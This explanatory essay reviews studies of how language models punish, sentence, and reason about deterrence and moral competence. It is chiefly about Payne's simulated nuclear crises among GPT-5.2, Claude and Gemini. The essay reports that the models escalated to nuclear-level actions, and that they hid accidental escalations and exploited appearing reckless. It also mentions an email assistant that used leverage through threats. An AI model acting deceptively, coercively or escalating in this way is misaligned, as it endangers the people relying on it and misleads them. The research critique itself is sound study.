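Steering a model is a more direct way to test whether its emotion concepts affect its choices. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparks of Rationality* with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, though they had it choose between gambles and safe sums of money, not decide on punishments. Steering it towards fear made it more cautious, but its choices still depended on how much it could win.

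Tak and colleagues also tried describing the emotion in the prompt, which had cruder effects. When the prompt called for mild fear, the model never gambled, however good the odds. They call this "thinking about emotion", as opposed to "emotional thinking". In one of their examples, the model reasons that it should avoid gambles because the user wants it to show fear. Some of the models in Liu and colleagues' game may similarly have taken the questions about feelings as a hint to act on those feelings.

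### When models punish one another

The models in Liu and colleagues' game were bystanders. In Teo's working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), model agents punish one another, which makes revenge possible. The payoffs are the same as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment with a shared project, so each agent has 20 tokens a round to contribute or keep. The same four agents stay together for ten rounds and don't find out who punished them.

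Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, another Alibaba model, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion adjustable numbers. The table shows the average contribution in the final round with and without the option to punish. The last column gives the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

| Model size | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Correlation |
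|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | 0.04 |

Among people, the option to punish raises final contributions by about 12 tokens. The models contributed slightly less when they could punish, and hardly any retaliated.

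The prompts may explain why the models seemed neither deterred nor vengeful. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists what everyone contributed in that round, but not any punishment the agent has received. The printed prompts for contributions don't mention punishment either, though they show the agent's past earnings. If the agents could only find out that they had been punished by noticing that they had earned less than expected, it isn't surprising that they neither retaliated nor contributed more.

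People sometimes take revenge in this kind of game even when they don't know who punished them. Free riders who have been punished may punish generous players in return, because they suspect those players did it. Three of the models also punished generous players more than stingy ones, but two of them, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, did so in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. The largest model tended to punish the agents who contributed least. Teo warns that these patterns were unstable, and that the software recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read the size of an agent's punishment.

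Teo's results don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues, because a model could readily punish unfairness yet not respond to being punished. The choice of models probably matters too. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five models in a third-party punishment game with the same payoffs as Liu and colleagues' game. DeepSeek-V3 punished most unfair splits and largely ignored the cost, whereas the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which Teo also used, rarely punished anyone.

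How much a model punishes also depends on what else it can do. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a similar game in which they could spend a token to take 3 from another agent or give it 1. People in an earlier version punished 1.66 times for every reward. DeepSeek-V3 punished about once for every 20 rewards, GPT-4o practically never punished, and o3-mini also rewarded more than it punished. None of the DeepSeek-V3 agents was a free rider, so they had less to punish. Still, the model's severity as an observer may have come partly from having no other way to respond to an unfair split.

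Much more capable models have since replaced most of those tested here, and it is hard to guess how the newer ones would play. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models took more account of the cost of punishing than other models did. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, reasoning models were often worse at cooperating. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed about 5 of its 20 tokens on average, compared with 14 for DeepSeek-V3. If reasoning makes models weigh costs more carefully, newer ones may be less likely to pay to punish.

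### Punishing in public and in private

People may punish a cheat to look trustworthy, a reason unrelated to what the cheat deserves. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, used GPT-4o to replicate a 2016 experiment on this motive by Jillian Jordan and colleagues. An observer sees someone with $10 share none of it and can pay $2 to take $6 from that person. The observer then plays a second game with a new partner, who knows whether the observer punished and decides how much money to entrust to the observer.

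At first, every GPT-4o agent punished. Cross and colleagues got more humanlike variation by giving each agent a background and personality. They also had each agent describe its approach to fairness "vs maximizing your own payoff", which may itself have reduced punishment by presenting selfishness as an option.

They also prompted the agents to think about what kind of person their partner was. With both additions, the agents behaved more like people, entrusting 50% of their money to partners who had punished and 41% to those who hadn't, compared with 62% and 45% in the human experiment. The punishers were also more trustworthy, returning 55% of what they received, while the others returned 45%.

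Cross and colleagues then told some of the agents that their next partner wouldn't learn what they had done. In a sample of 400, 64.8% punished when the decision was public and 48.9% when it was private. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-percentage-point difference to concern for reputation, and most of the remaining punishment to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. They present this as a prediction about people that experiments could test.

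This result is weaker evidence about GPT-4o's own motives, because the reputation at stake belongs to a character who exists only during the game. The model evidently represents the fact that people punish more when others will know about it, and it applied this to the characters it was playing. That is part of understanding why people punish, but it doesn't show that the model wants to be thought well of. The agents without personalities punished every time, so they gave no sign of such a motive.

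The private punishments aren't evidence of a retributive motive either. Cross and colleagues hid them from the observer's next partner, whereas Crockett and colleagues hid punishments from the person being punished. GPT-4o's characters could therefore have been trying to teach the selfish player a lesson.

### Setting sentences

Sentencing lets a model be proportionate, which Liu and colleagues' game didn't, because a judge can choose between six months in prison and six years. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the paper presents as a sign that models can be more accurate than human judges.

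A machine could do well on this test without reading the case. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A machine that always gave 10 years would differ from it by only 2. The models may have done something much more intelligent, but closeness to the average can't show that they did.

Another comparison, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), used real cases. It found that the models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were about as severe. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted the data in October 2024, so the models tested are now more than two years old.

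A model that matches the courts has learned what sentence a crime usually gets, but the match doesn't show what its choice of sentence is based on. The sentences in statutes and earlier judgments reflect both what offenders deserve and what might deter others, so a model can reproduce them without distinguishing the two.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. According to Tech.co's *Study*, GPT-4o followed the law in over 90% of cases, whereas a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65% of the time.

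Retributivists would prefer GPT-4o's approach if the sympathetic details had nothing to do with the crime, but they might not if those details made the defendant less blameworthy and so affected what he deserved. In any case, the model was ruling on an appeal and didn't have to choose a sentence.

Details irrelevant to both retribution and deterrence can influence the sentences that models recommend. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analyses 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models. On average, the models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. A defendant's sexual orientation doesn't affect how much punishment they deserve, and there is no obvious reason why it would take more to deter heterosexual people.

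*LLMs on Trial* (2025) looks for unfairness on a much larger scale, using 177,100 sets of case facts. Its prompt tells the model to act as an expert judge in Chinese law and give the sentence without explanation. This makes the answers easy to compare but leaves out the model's reasons.

None of these experiments separates retribution from deterrence. Doing so would require something like the study by Carlsmith and colleagues, in which students read about crimes that varied in how blameworthy they were and how hard they were to detect.

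*Incorporating Legal Logic into Deep Learning* (2025) describes a system that predicts whether Chinese courts will grant probation. Its designers built in a distinction between retribution and prevention, using the facts of the crime to represent retribution and a separate set of legal elements to represent prevention. They trained the system to predict what courts do, so its predictions don't show which reason for punishment a general-purpose language model would favour.

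In *Law in Silico* (2025), the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 simulates potential offenders, who commit fewer thefts and assaults when they expect more severe punishment. This is evidence about whether a model can predict deterrence, but it doesn't explain why the model would punish anyone.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) provides more direct evidence about desert. In the study, people and four models rated how moral various actions were. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. They seem not to have accounted for the one word that determines whether the prisoners deserve to be in prison, though newer models might well do so. Even the people's ratings don't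 isolate desert, because freeing guilty prisoners also weakens deterrence by making punishment less certain.

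## How language models reason about deterrence

Whether one government can deter another depends almost entirely on what the other side believes, because there is no court to enforce its warnings in the way that police and prisons enforce a judge's warnings to thieves. Researchers have recently tested how language models handle this by having them lead or advise simulated nuclear-armed states.

To deter an attack, a state must be able to do serious harm and must say which act will trigger it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will answer a nuclear attack by destroying the world, but doesn't tell anyone. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) quotes Dr. Strangelove's complaint that the whole point of the machine is lost if it is kept secret. The other side must also find the threat credible and believe that it will escape the harm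 if it complies. Strategists call this last condition assurance.

Every element except communication appears in the condition that explained why Alex, the email assistant, lost its leverage: (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *c* > *g*. Capability determines *c*, the harm the threatener can do. Credibility is *p*₁, the probability that he does that harm if the target goes ahead. Assurance means a low *p*₀, the probability that he does it even if the target complies.

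### Schelling on commitment and madness

The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He distinguished deterrent threats, which the target can comply with by doing nothing, from compellent threats, which require the target to act. "Don't invade Estonia" is a deterrent threat, and "Get out of Estonia" is a compellent one.

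Compelling an opponent is usually harder than deterring one. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) give several reasons in *Delegating Destruction*. A leader who withdraws his army has visibly given in, whereas one who never invades can say he didn't want to. People also tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to get something new, and giving in can leave a state weaker when the next threat comes. Some threats are hard to classify. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened to respond to NATO intervention with nuclear weapons, it would be trying both to deter NATO from attacking and to compel it to abandon its promise to defend Estonia.

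Nuclear threats are hard to make credible when both sides can retaliate, because both know that carrying one out would be close to suicide. This is the same commitment problem that a calculating defender has with an aggressor, but with far more at stake. Schelling's best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can still swerve.

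A state can also threaten to create a risk of war, which is easier to believe than a threat of certain war. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by seizing a province, and each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The defender can put missiles on alert and send troops to the border, so that a war might start without anyone choosing it. The attacker should give up once that risk exceeds 1%, because 1% of 1,000 is 10. If the defender would lose 20 by losing the province, it should accept a risk of up to 2% to keep it. It can therefore win by creating a risk of 1.5%. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It is dangerous because neither side knows how much the other stands to gain or lose, and each may keep raising the risk because it believes the other is about to stop.

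Schelling also saw that it can be rational to seem irrational. A leader who looks mad enough to start a nuclear war doesn't need to explain why starting one would be in his interest. But seeming mad weakens assurance, because others have less reason to do as he says if he might launch his missiles whatever they do.

### Nuclear crises between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models reason about such threats. Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, which makes 21 games, and the games lasted 329 turns in all. A turn went like this:

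1. Each model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted what its opponent would do next.
3. It chose a public signal of what it intended and a private action, which didn't have to match.
4. Both actions took effect at the same time. The side with the more aggressive action gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out attack on cities. Payne gave each action a number from −95 to 1,000 for scoring, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. A side that got 5 points ahead on territory won outright. Twelve of the games also had a deadline, when the side with more territory won.

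At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. According to Payne, tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were also used in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached threats of a strategic attack. The figure for tactical use may be a little too high because it counts every action at or above the level of a tactical strike. Two of the higher actions are threats to destroy cities, which a model could make without having fired anything.

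All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that Payne added to represent the confusion of a real crisis. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 once chose a final warning and once chose several tactical strikes, and both times the software changed its choice to all-out war. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this result.

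The accidents also tested communication between the models. A model that had an accident was informed that it was unintended, but its opponent saw only the attack. Payne's prompts invited models to consider explaining their accidents, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation had been a mistake. Some planned to benefit from looking more reckless than they were. Their opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression.

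### Reasoning about credibility

The models often discussed commitment and credibility. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Gemini once called its own unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait", and described it as a strategy in 29% of its turns.

Payne writes that the models produced such ideas spontaneously, but his prompts encouraged this. He instructed each model to rate its opponent's credibility every turn, and he described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. When a model playing that leader produces text about the advantages of seeming unpredictable, it may only be following the role description.

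The models' use of the idea of credibility is better evidence that they have it. Claude's actions matched its public signals 84% of the time when they were mild, but went beyond its signals 70% of the time when they were around the nuclear threshold. Its opponents could see this record, yet mostly failed to adjust. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats in the tournament, but seldom acted on them in the games without a deadline. Claude noticed this and concluded that GPT-5.2 would back down if pressed.

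GPT-5.2's opponents found it credible in the sense that they rated it very likely to do what it said, but it usually held back. In the games without a deadline, it lost every match against another model, although it had more nuclear power than its opponents.

GPT-5.2 won six of eight games that had a deadline. In one of them, Claude was far ahead with one turn left. An earlier nuclear threat from GPT-5.2 had come to nothing, so Claude inferred that its opponent's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won. Claude's inference was reasonable given GPT-5.2's record, but someone who fully understood deterrence would also have considered how the deadline changed the value of backing down and what GPT-5.2 still had to lose.

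### What it means that threats rarely worked

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at or above the level of a tactical strike, the figure is 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix.

The appendix counts the turns on which a model chose such an action and another turn followed, showing the opponent's response. The opponent de-escalated after four of these 28 turns: one of Claude's twelve, one of Gemini's nine and two of GPT-5.2's seven. That is 14%, and a fifth case would have made it 18%, so the two figures may differ by a single turn. In an article for his university, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne applies the 25% figure to tactical strikes, although in the paper it refers to the much larger group of nuclear-level actions.

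A bigger problem is that de-escalation is a poor measure of deterrence. Suppose Alpha warns Beta not to go beyond border raids, and Beta carries on with border raids. The warning has worked as a deterrent, but Beta hasn't de-escalated. Payne reports that 27% of conditional threats led to de-escalation and that in the other 73% the opponent "maintained or escalated", so Beta's compliance would count as a failure. These figures mostly measure how often a threat compelled an opponent to retreat.

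It would also help to know how often opponents de-escalated after non-nuclear moves. Nuclear threats were fairly effective if that rate was 10%, but made things worse if it was 40%.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in the whole tournament. The models lowered the level of violence at times, but the mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

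The rules explain some of this. A side that backed down while its opponent held firm lost territory, and neither could wait for the other to go first because both moved at once. A model could publicly promise to spare an opponent who withdrew, but it would gain territory by breaking the promise, so there was very little assurance in the game. Threats will often fail in these conditions, even between players who understand deterrence perfectly, because giving in doesn't make a player safer.

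### A benchmark with calmer results

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published six months after Payne's paper, gives a much less dramatic picture. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. In those, the models advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose among five courses of action: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

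The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers about escalation. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Jensen and colleagues tested mostly different models from Payne, but both studies included GPT-5.2. It reached the level of a tactical strike in 64% of Payne's games and almost never recommended one in Jensen and colleagues' study, so the studies' designs must account for much of the difference.

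One reason is that the studies count different things. Payne's best-known percentages are shares of games, and each game contained about 31 choices, two for every turn. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, and the choices were independent, nearly half of games would include at least one nuclear strike. The Common Dreams headline *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) greatly overstates how often the models made that choice, because 95% is the share of games in which they used nuclear weapons at least once.

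Payne's appendix allows a rough estimate of how often the models chose an action at or above the level of a tactical strike. It lists 28 such choices out of the tournament's 658, but it leaves out the final turns, which could add at most 42 more. The rate was therefore between 4% and 11%, and some of those actions were threats. That is still more than Jensen and colleagues found, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 2% and 95%.

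The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the scenarios. In their benchmark, Jensen and colleagues asked models for a single recommendation, with no opponent to respond and nothing to win. Payne's models had a score, a rival who kept escalating and a memory of previous betrayals. They could also choose a "limited" nuclear strike from a list that included much worse options, whereas the benchmark had only one option for nuclear use.

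The benchmark results are also a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from any single game. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne ran 21 games across seven scenarios, too few to repeat each pairing in each scenario, so some of the differences he found between models may be due to chance.

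A model that recommends a nuclear threat one day and negotiations the next, given the same facts, may have the concept of deterrence, but it is harder to say that its verdict on whether to make the threat is justified. Jensen and colleagues point out, however, that a consistent model isn't necessarily a restrained one. Of the eight models, Gemini was the most consistent in crises and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons.

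Some changes in the answers could be reasonable. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. States differ in when they say they would use nuclear weapons, and a quarter of a sample of answers about China mentioned its promise never to use them first. An adviser who knew these policies might well give different governments different advice. But the study can't separate such good advice from stereotypes about North Korea.

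### Whether the missing ingredient is dread

Payne noticed that his models showed little horror at the prospect of nuclear war. One explanation he considers is that they lack human fear. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev were afraid of a nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and their fear may have helped prevent one. According to Common Dreams, Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, suggested that the problem may go beyond missing emotions and that models may not understand "stakes" as humans do.

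A lack of dread can't explain why models escalate in one setting and hold back in another, though it might make them more willing to escalate in general. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. If models feel nothing, GPT-5.2 lacked dread in both groups of games. The models in the benchmark lacked it too, yet they almost never recommended a strike.

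Fear can make leaders less cautious, since a leader who is terrified that the enemy is about to attack has a reason to attack first. Gemini chose all-out war in a scenario built around this danger. Both sides received a prompt saying that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation.

The most obvious rival explanation is the game's incentives. Territory decided who won, more aggressive actions gained territory, and civilian deaths didn't affect the score. A player who understands these rules will escalate, with or without feelings. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes a different model-run crisis in which two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute set their own aims. They ended the crisis without going to war, and did so again after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The designers had expected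 escalation because of earlier studies, including Payne's.

Payne also had the models play leaders. One leader was afraid of looking weak, and the other had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. In some scenarios the prompt included a warning that allies would defect if the leader backed down. Payne argues that these roles can't have determined what the models did, because different models behaved very differently in the same roles. This is a good reason to think the roles don't explain the differences between the models, but they could still have pushed all three towards escalation and away from concessions.

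Describing a decision as part of a game can affect whether a model will make it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the study took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. People also make this distinction, and someone who destroys cities in a computer game may be horrified by the thought of a real nuclear war.

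The training text may be another cause. Models have read a great deal of Cold War strategy, some of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. According to Jensen and colleagues, the same study found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. The models have no more feeling in one language than in the other, so the difference probably comes from what people have written in each. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons includes the testimony of people who survived them. If that testimony is why the models recommend fewer strikes, they have picked up some of the effect of human dread from text without feeling dread themselves.

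### What people do

A fair test of the dread explanation would have people play Payne's game under the same rules, and nobody seems to have done this. In the closest comparison, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, models can be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affect the models' behaviour. The wargame had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the experts would have stopped at the nuclear threshold that Payne's models crossed.

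Reid Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 wargames that American officials and strategists played during the Cold War, and found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. This fits the idea that people have an aversion to using nuclear weapons that Payne's models lack. But the players were discussing realistic crises with colleagues who would remember what they said, and they weren't collecting points for territory, which may also explain their reluctance.

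Ordinary people answering a survey are less reluctant to use nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,957 Americans read an article about an imaginary war with Iran that the United States would probably win on the ground. They chose between continuing the ground war and ending it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 13.8% preferred it if the article didn't mention American losses, and 50% preferred it if the article said 40,000 Americans would die in the ground war. When the strike would kill 2 million, mentioning those losses raised support from 14.8% to 35.9%.

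These people were capable of dread, and some clearly felt it. One who chose a strike wrote, "I hate that I'm thinking this way." About 70% of choices were for the ground war, so horror may well have held most people back, but a large minority were still willing to destroy a city.

The survey also found a link between wanting to punish and choosing a nuclear strike. The researchers gave people a point for each of eight attitudes, such as supporting the death penalty or agreeing that some people deserve to suffer. Those with five or more points were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those with none or one. More than 40% of this high-scoring group would have killed at least 100,000 civilians to save 100 American soldiers. Some of the eight items, including views on gun ownership and abortion, measure politics as much as a wish to punish. Still, the result suggests that emotions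 can push people towards nuclear weapons as well as away from them. A machine without a desire to punish would lack one of the reasons humans have for using nuclear weapons.

Another result is relevant to Payne's long list of actions. Among people who had first considered only the strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6% preferred it to the ground war. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40%. The smaller strike looked moderate next to the larger one. A similar comparison may have led GPT-5.2 to describe several tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". If so, the model made a mistake that people also make, and we don't need a lack of dread to explain it.

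Survey respondents don't face an opponent who can fire back, so their answers are only a rough guide to what people would do in Payne's game. Steering the models would be a more direct test. Tak and colleagues made a small model more cautious about gambling by steering it towards fear. If the same steering kept Payne's models from using nuclear weapons, even under a deadline, then something that works like dread would affect their decisions, whether or not they felt anything.

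### Retaliation without anger

A machine's lack of feeling could be an advantage to someone making threats. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a nuclear threat is more credible if a computer will carry it out automatically. A human leader may back out at the last moment because retaliating would be suicidal. A computer will retaliate anyway unless somebody has programmed it to take that into account, so a leader who switches it on gives up the chance to back out.

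Schwartz and Horowitz base their argument on the loss of human control and don't mention anger. But their machine provides the kind of commitment that, according to Robert Frank, people need a hot temper to make.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a retaliation system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. It monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it couldn't, the power to launch the remaining missiles passed to officers in a bunker. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls this "revenge-from-the-grave" but says it was meant to strengthen deterrence. Both descriptions could be right, because by the time the missiles were launched, there would be little left for deterrence to protect.

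Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes threats more believable by asking people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO attacked its forces there. In one version Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

In the first experiment, 800 members of the public rated Russia as 12.3 percentage points more likely to carry out the threat when it was automated. Automation also made people more willing to back down, with 20% strongly opposed to defying Putin, compared with 10.9% when the decision was his. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, no longer stated that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

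In the third experiment, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) put the chance of a Russian strike at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, so automation made the threat no more credible to them. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

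In the first experiment, automation also weakened assurance. People thought an automated system was over 13 percentage points more likely to launch by mistake, even if NATO stayed out of Estonia. Automation therefore raised *p*₀ about as much as *p*₁, and the difference between them hardly changed. By the formula, the automated threat should have been no more effective than the ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident may encourage people to back down. That makes sense if backing down would end the crisis and get the system switched off, but if the system stayed on, the people who backed down would have given up Estonia and still be in danger.

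The automatic system in these experiments follows a rule, and it is frightening because nobody can talk it out of doing so. A language model in the same position could consider whether retaliation would achieve anything once the missiles had landed, and it might conclude that it wouldn't. GPT-5.2 made threats throughout Payne's open-ended games but mostly didn't carry them out. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. A government that wanted its enemies to be certain of retaliation would do better with a much simpler machine that had no concept of deterrence and so couldn't hold back because deterrence had already failed.

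## How to test whether a correct moral answer rests on understanding

A language model could correctly say that a secret punishment deters nobody yet understand deterrence no better than an automatic retaliation system does. It may have read the sentence somewhere, or learned that graders like it. To tell whether the model understands, a tester has to find out what its answer depends on.

### Performance and competence

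In *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, distinguished moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that "you can perform well but not understand". The difference matters to a hospital that wants a model to help allocate organs, because the next patient may be unlike anyone in the tests. A competent model should be able to handle that patient's case, but one that has only learned which answers people approve of might not.

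Haas and colleagues name three difficulties in testing for competence, the first of which they call the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing in the design of language models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. Training data also includes the standard test questions and what people wrote about them. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that are not in any model's training data, including some designed to expose a model that answers with whatever the user seems to want to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

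They also want testers to ask each question in several forms, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when the format changed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found an extreme case in a small version of Llama 2, a 2023 model. They asked it whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed when they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

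The second difficulty is that many considerations can bear on a case, and which ones matter depends on context. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects her surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose swapping such details in and out of a question. A competent model should change its answer when a relevant detail changes, but not when an irrelevant one does.

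The third is that reasonable moral views differ between cultures and areas of life, so a single answer key would mark some defensible answers as mistakes. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes testing for structural conditions instead of comparing models with people. That avoids choosing whose answers are right, but someone with a coherent belief in blood feuds might pass.

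### What reasoning tests have found

Most existing tests don't check what an answer depends on. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise them in *Beyond Verdicts* for concentrating on verdicts. *Position* (2026), which summarises their review, reports that even tests that look at a model's reasons seldom check whether those reasons support its decision.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divided moral competence into five tasks: picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, saying why they matter, reaching a conclusion and noticing what further information would help. They gave short moral stories to six models and to members of the public, then had nearly 600 other people compare the responses in pairs. On 12 published stories, no model did significantly worse than the public on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five.

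Published stories make the morally relevant details easier to spot, because their writers leave out irrelevant ones and use morally loaded words like "steal". For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new stories that avoided such words and surrounded the relevant details with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at picking out what mattered.

The reversal is smaller than it sounds. The log-odds that Kilov and colleagues report imply that an answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat one from a member of the public about 41% of the time, compared with about 45% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 47% for DeepSeek-V3. All six models were about as good as the public at giving reasons and reaching conclusions. The comparison was also a little unfair to the models, because Kilov and colleagues used only the best human response to each story.

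Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment. Perhaps their training doesn't help with everyday dilemmas. Or perhaps the people comparing the responses couldn't recognise good moral reasoning, in which case the results for models are doubtful too.

*MoReBench* (2025) instead had experts define good reasoning. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. A criterion might require the model to list everyone the decision affects. A language model then checked which criteria the tested models met in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

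On average, 14 models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 52.7% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 47.9% of those about weighing them against each other. (The paper's running text gives 41.5% for weighing, but the scores in its table average 47.9%.) We would expect this pattern if developers had worked harder on safe answers than on moral reasoning.

A score of about half on this test may not be bad, because experts who set out to write high-quality answers of about 500 words averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1 overall. Longer answers also tend to score higher, and small models often beat larger ones from the same family, apparently because they write more. For many commercial models, only a summary of the reasoning could be graded.

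Seth Lazar, one of Kilov's co-authors, has since defended the models against this benchmark in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). In that study, the models wrote criteria for a dilemma, as the philosophers had. Criteria by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed, while the same models' ordinary answers scored only about 70%. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap with abstract nouns, about which models knew much more than they brought up.

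The most surprising result is that four much smaller models, one with only 3 billion parameters, covered 81.2% to 86.2%. This is probably partly because nearly every language model can identify what bears on a moral dilemma, and partly because a long enough list will include most of what anyone would think of. Whichever explanation matters more, listing a consideration is easier than using it to make a decision.

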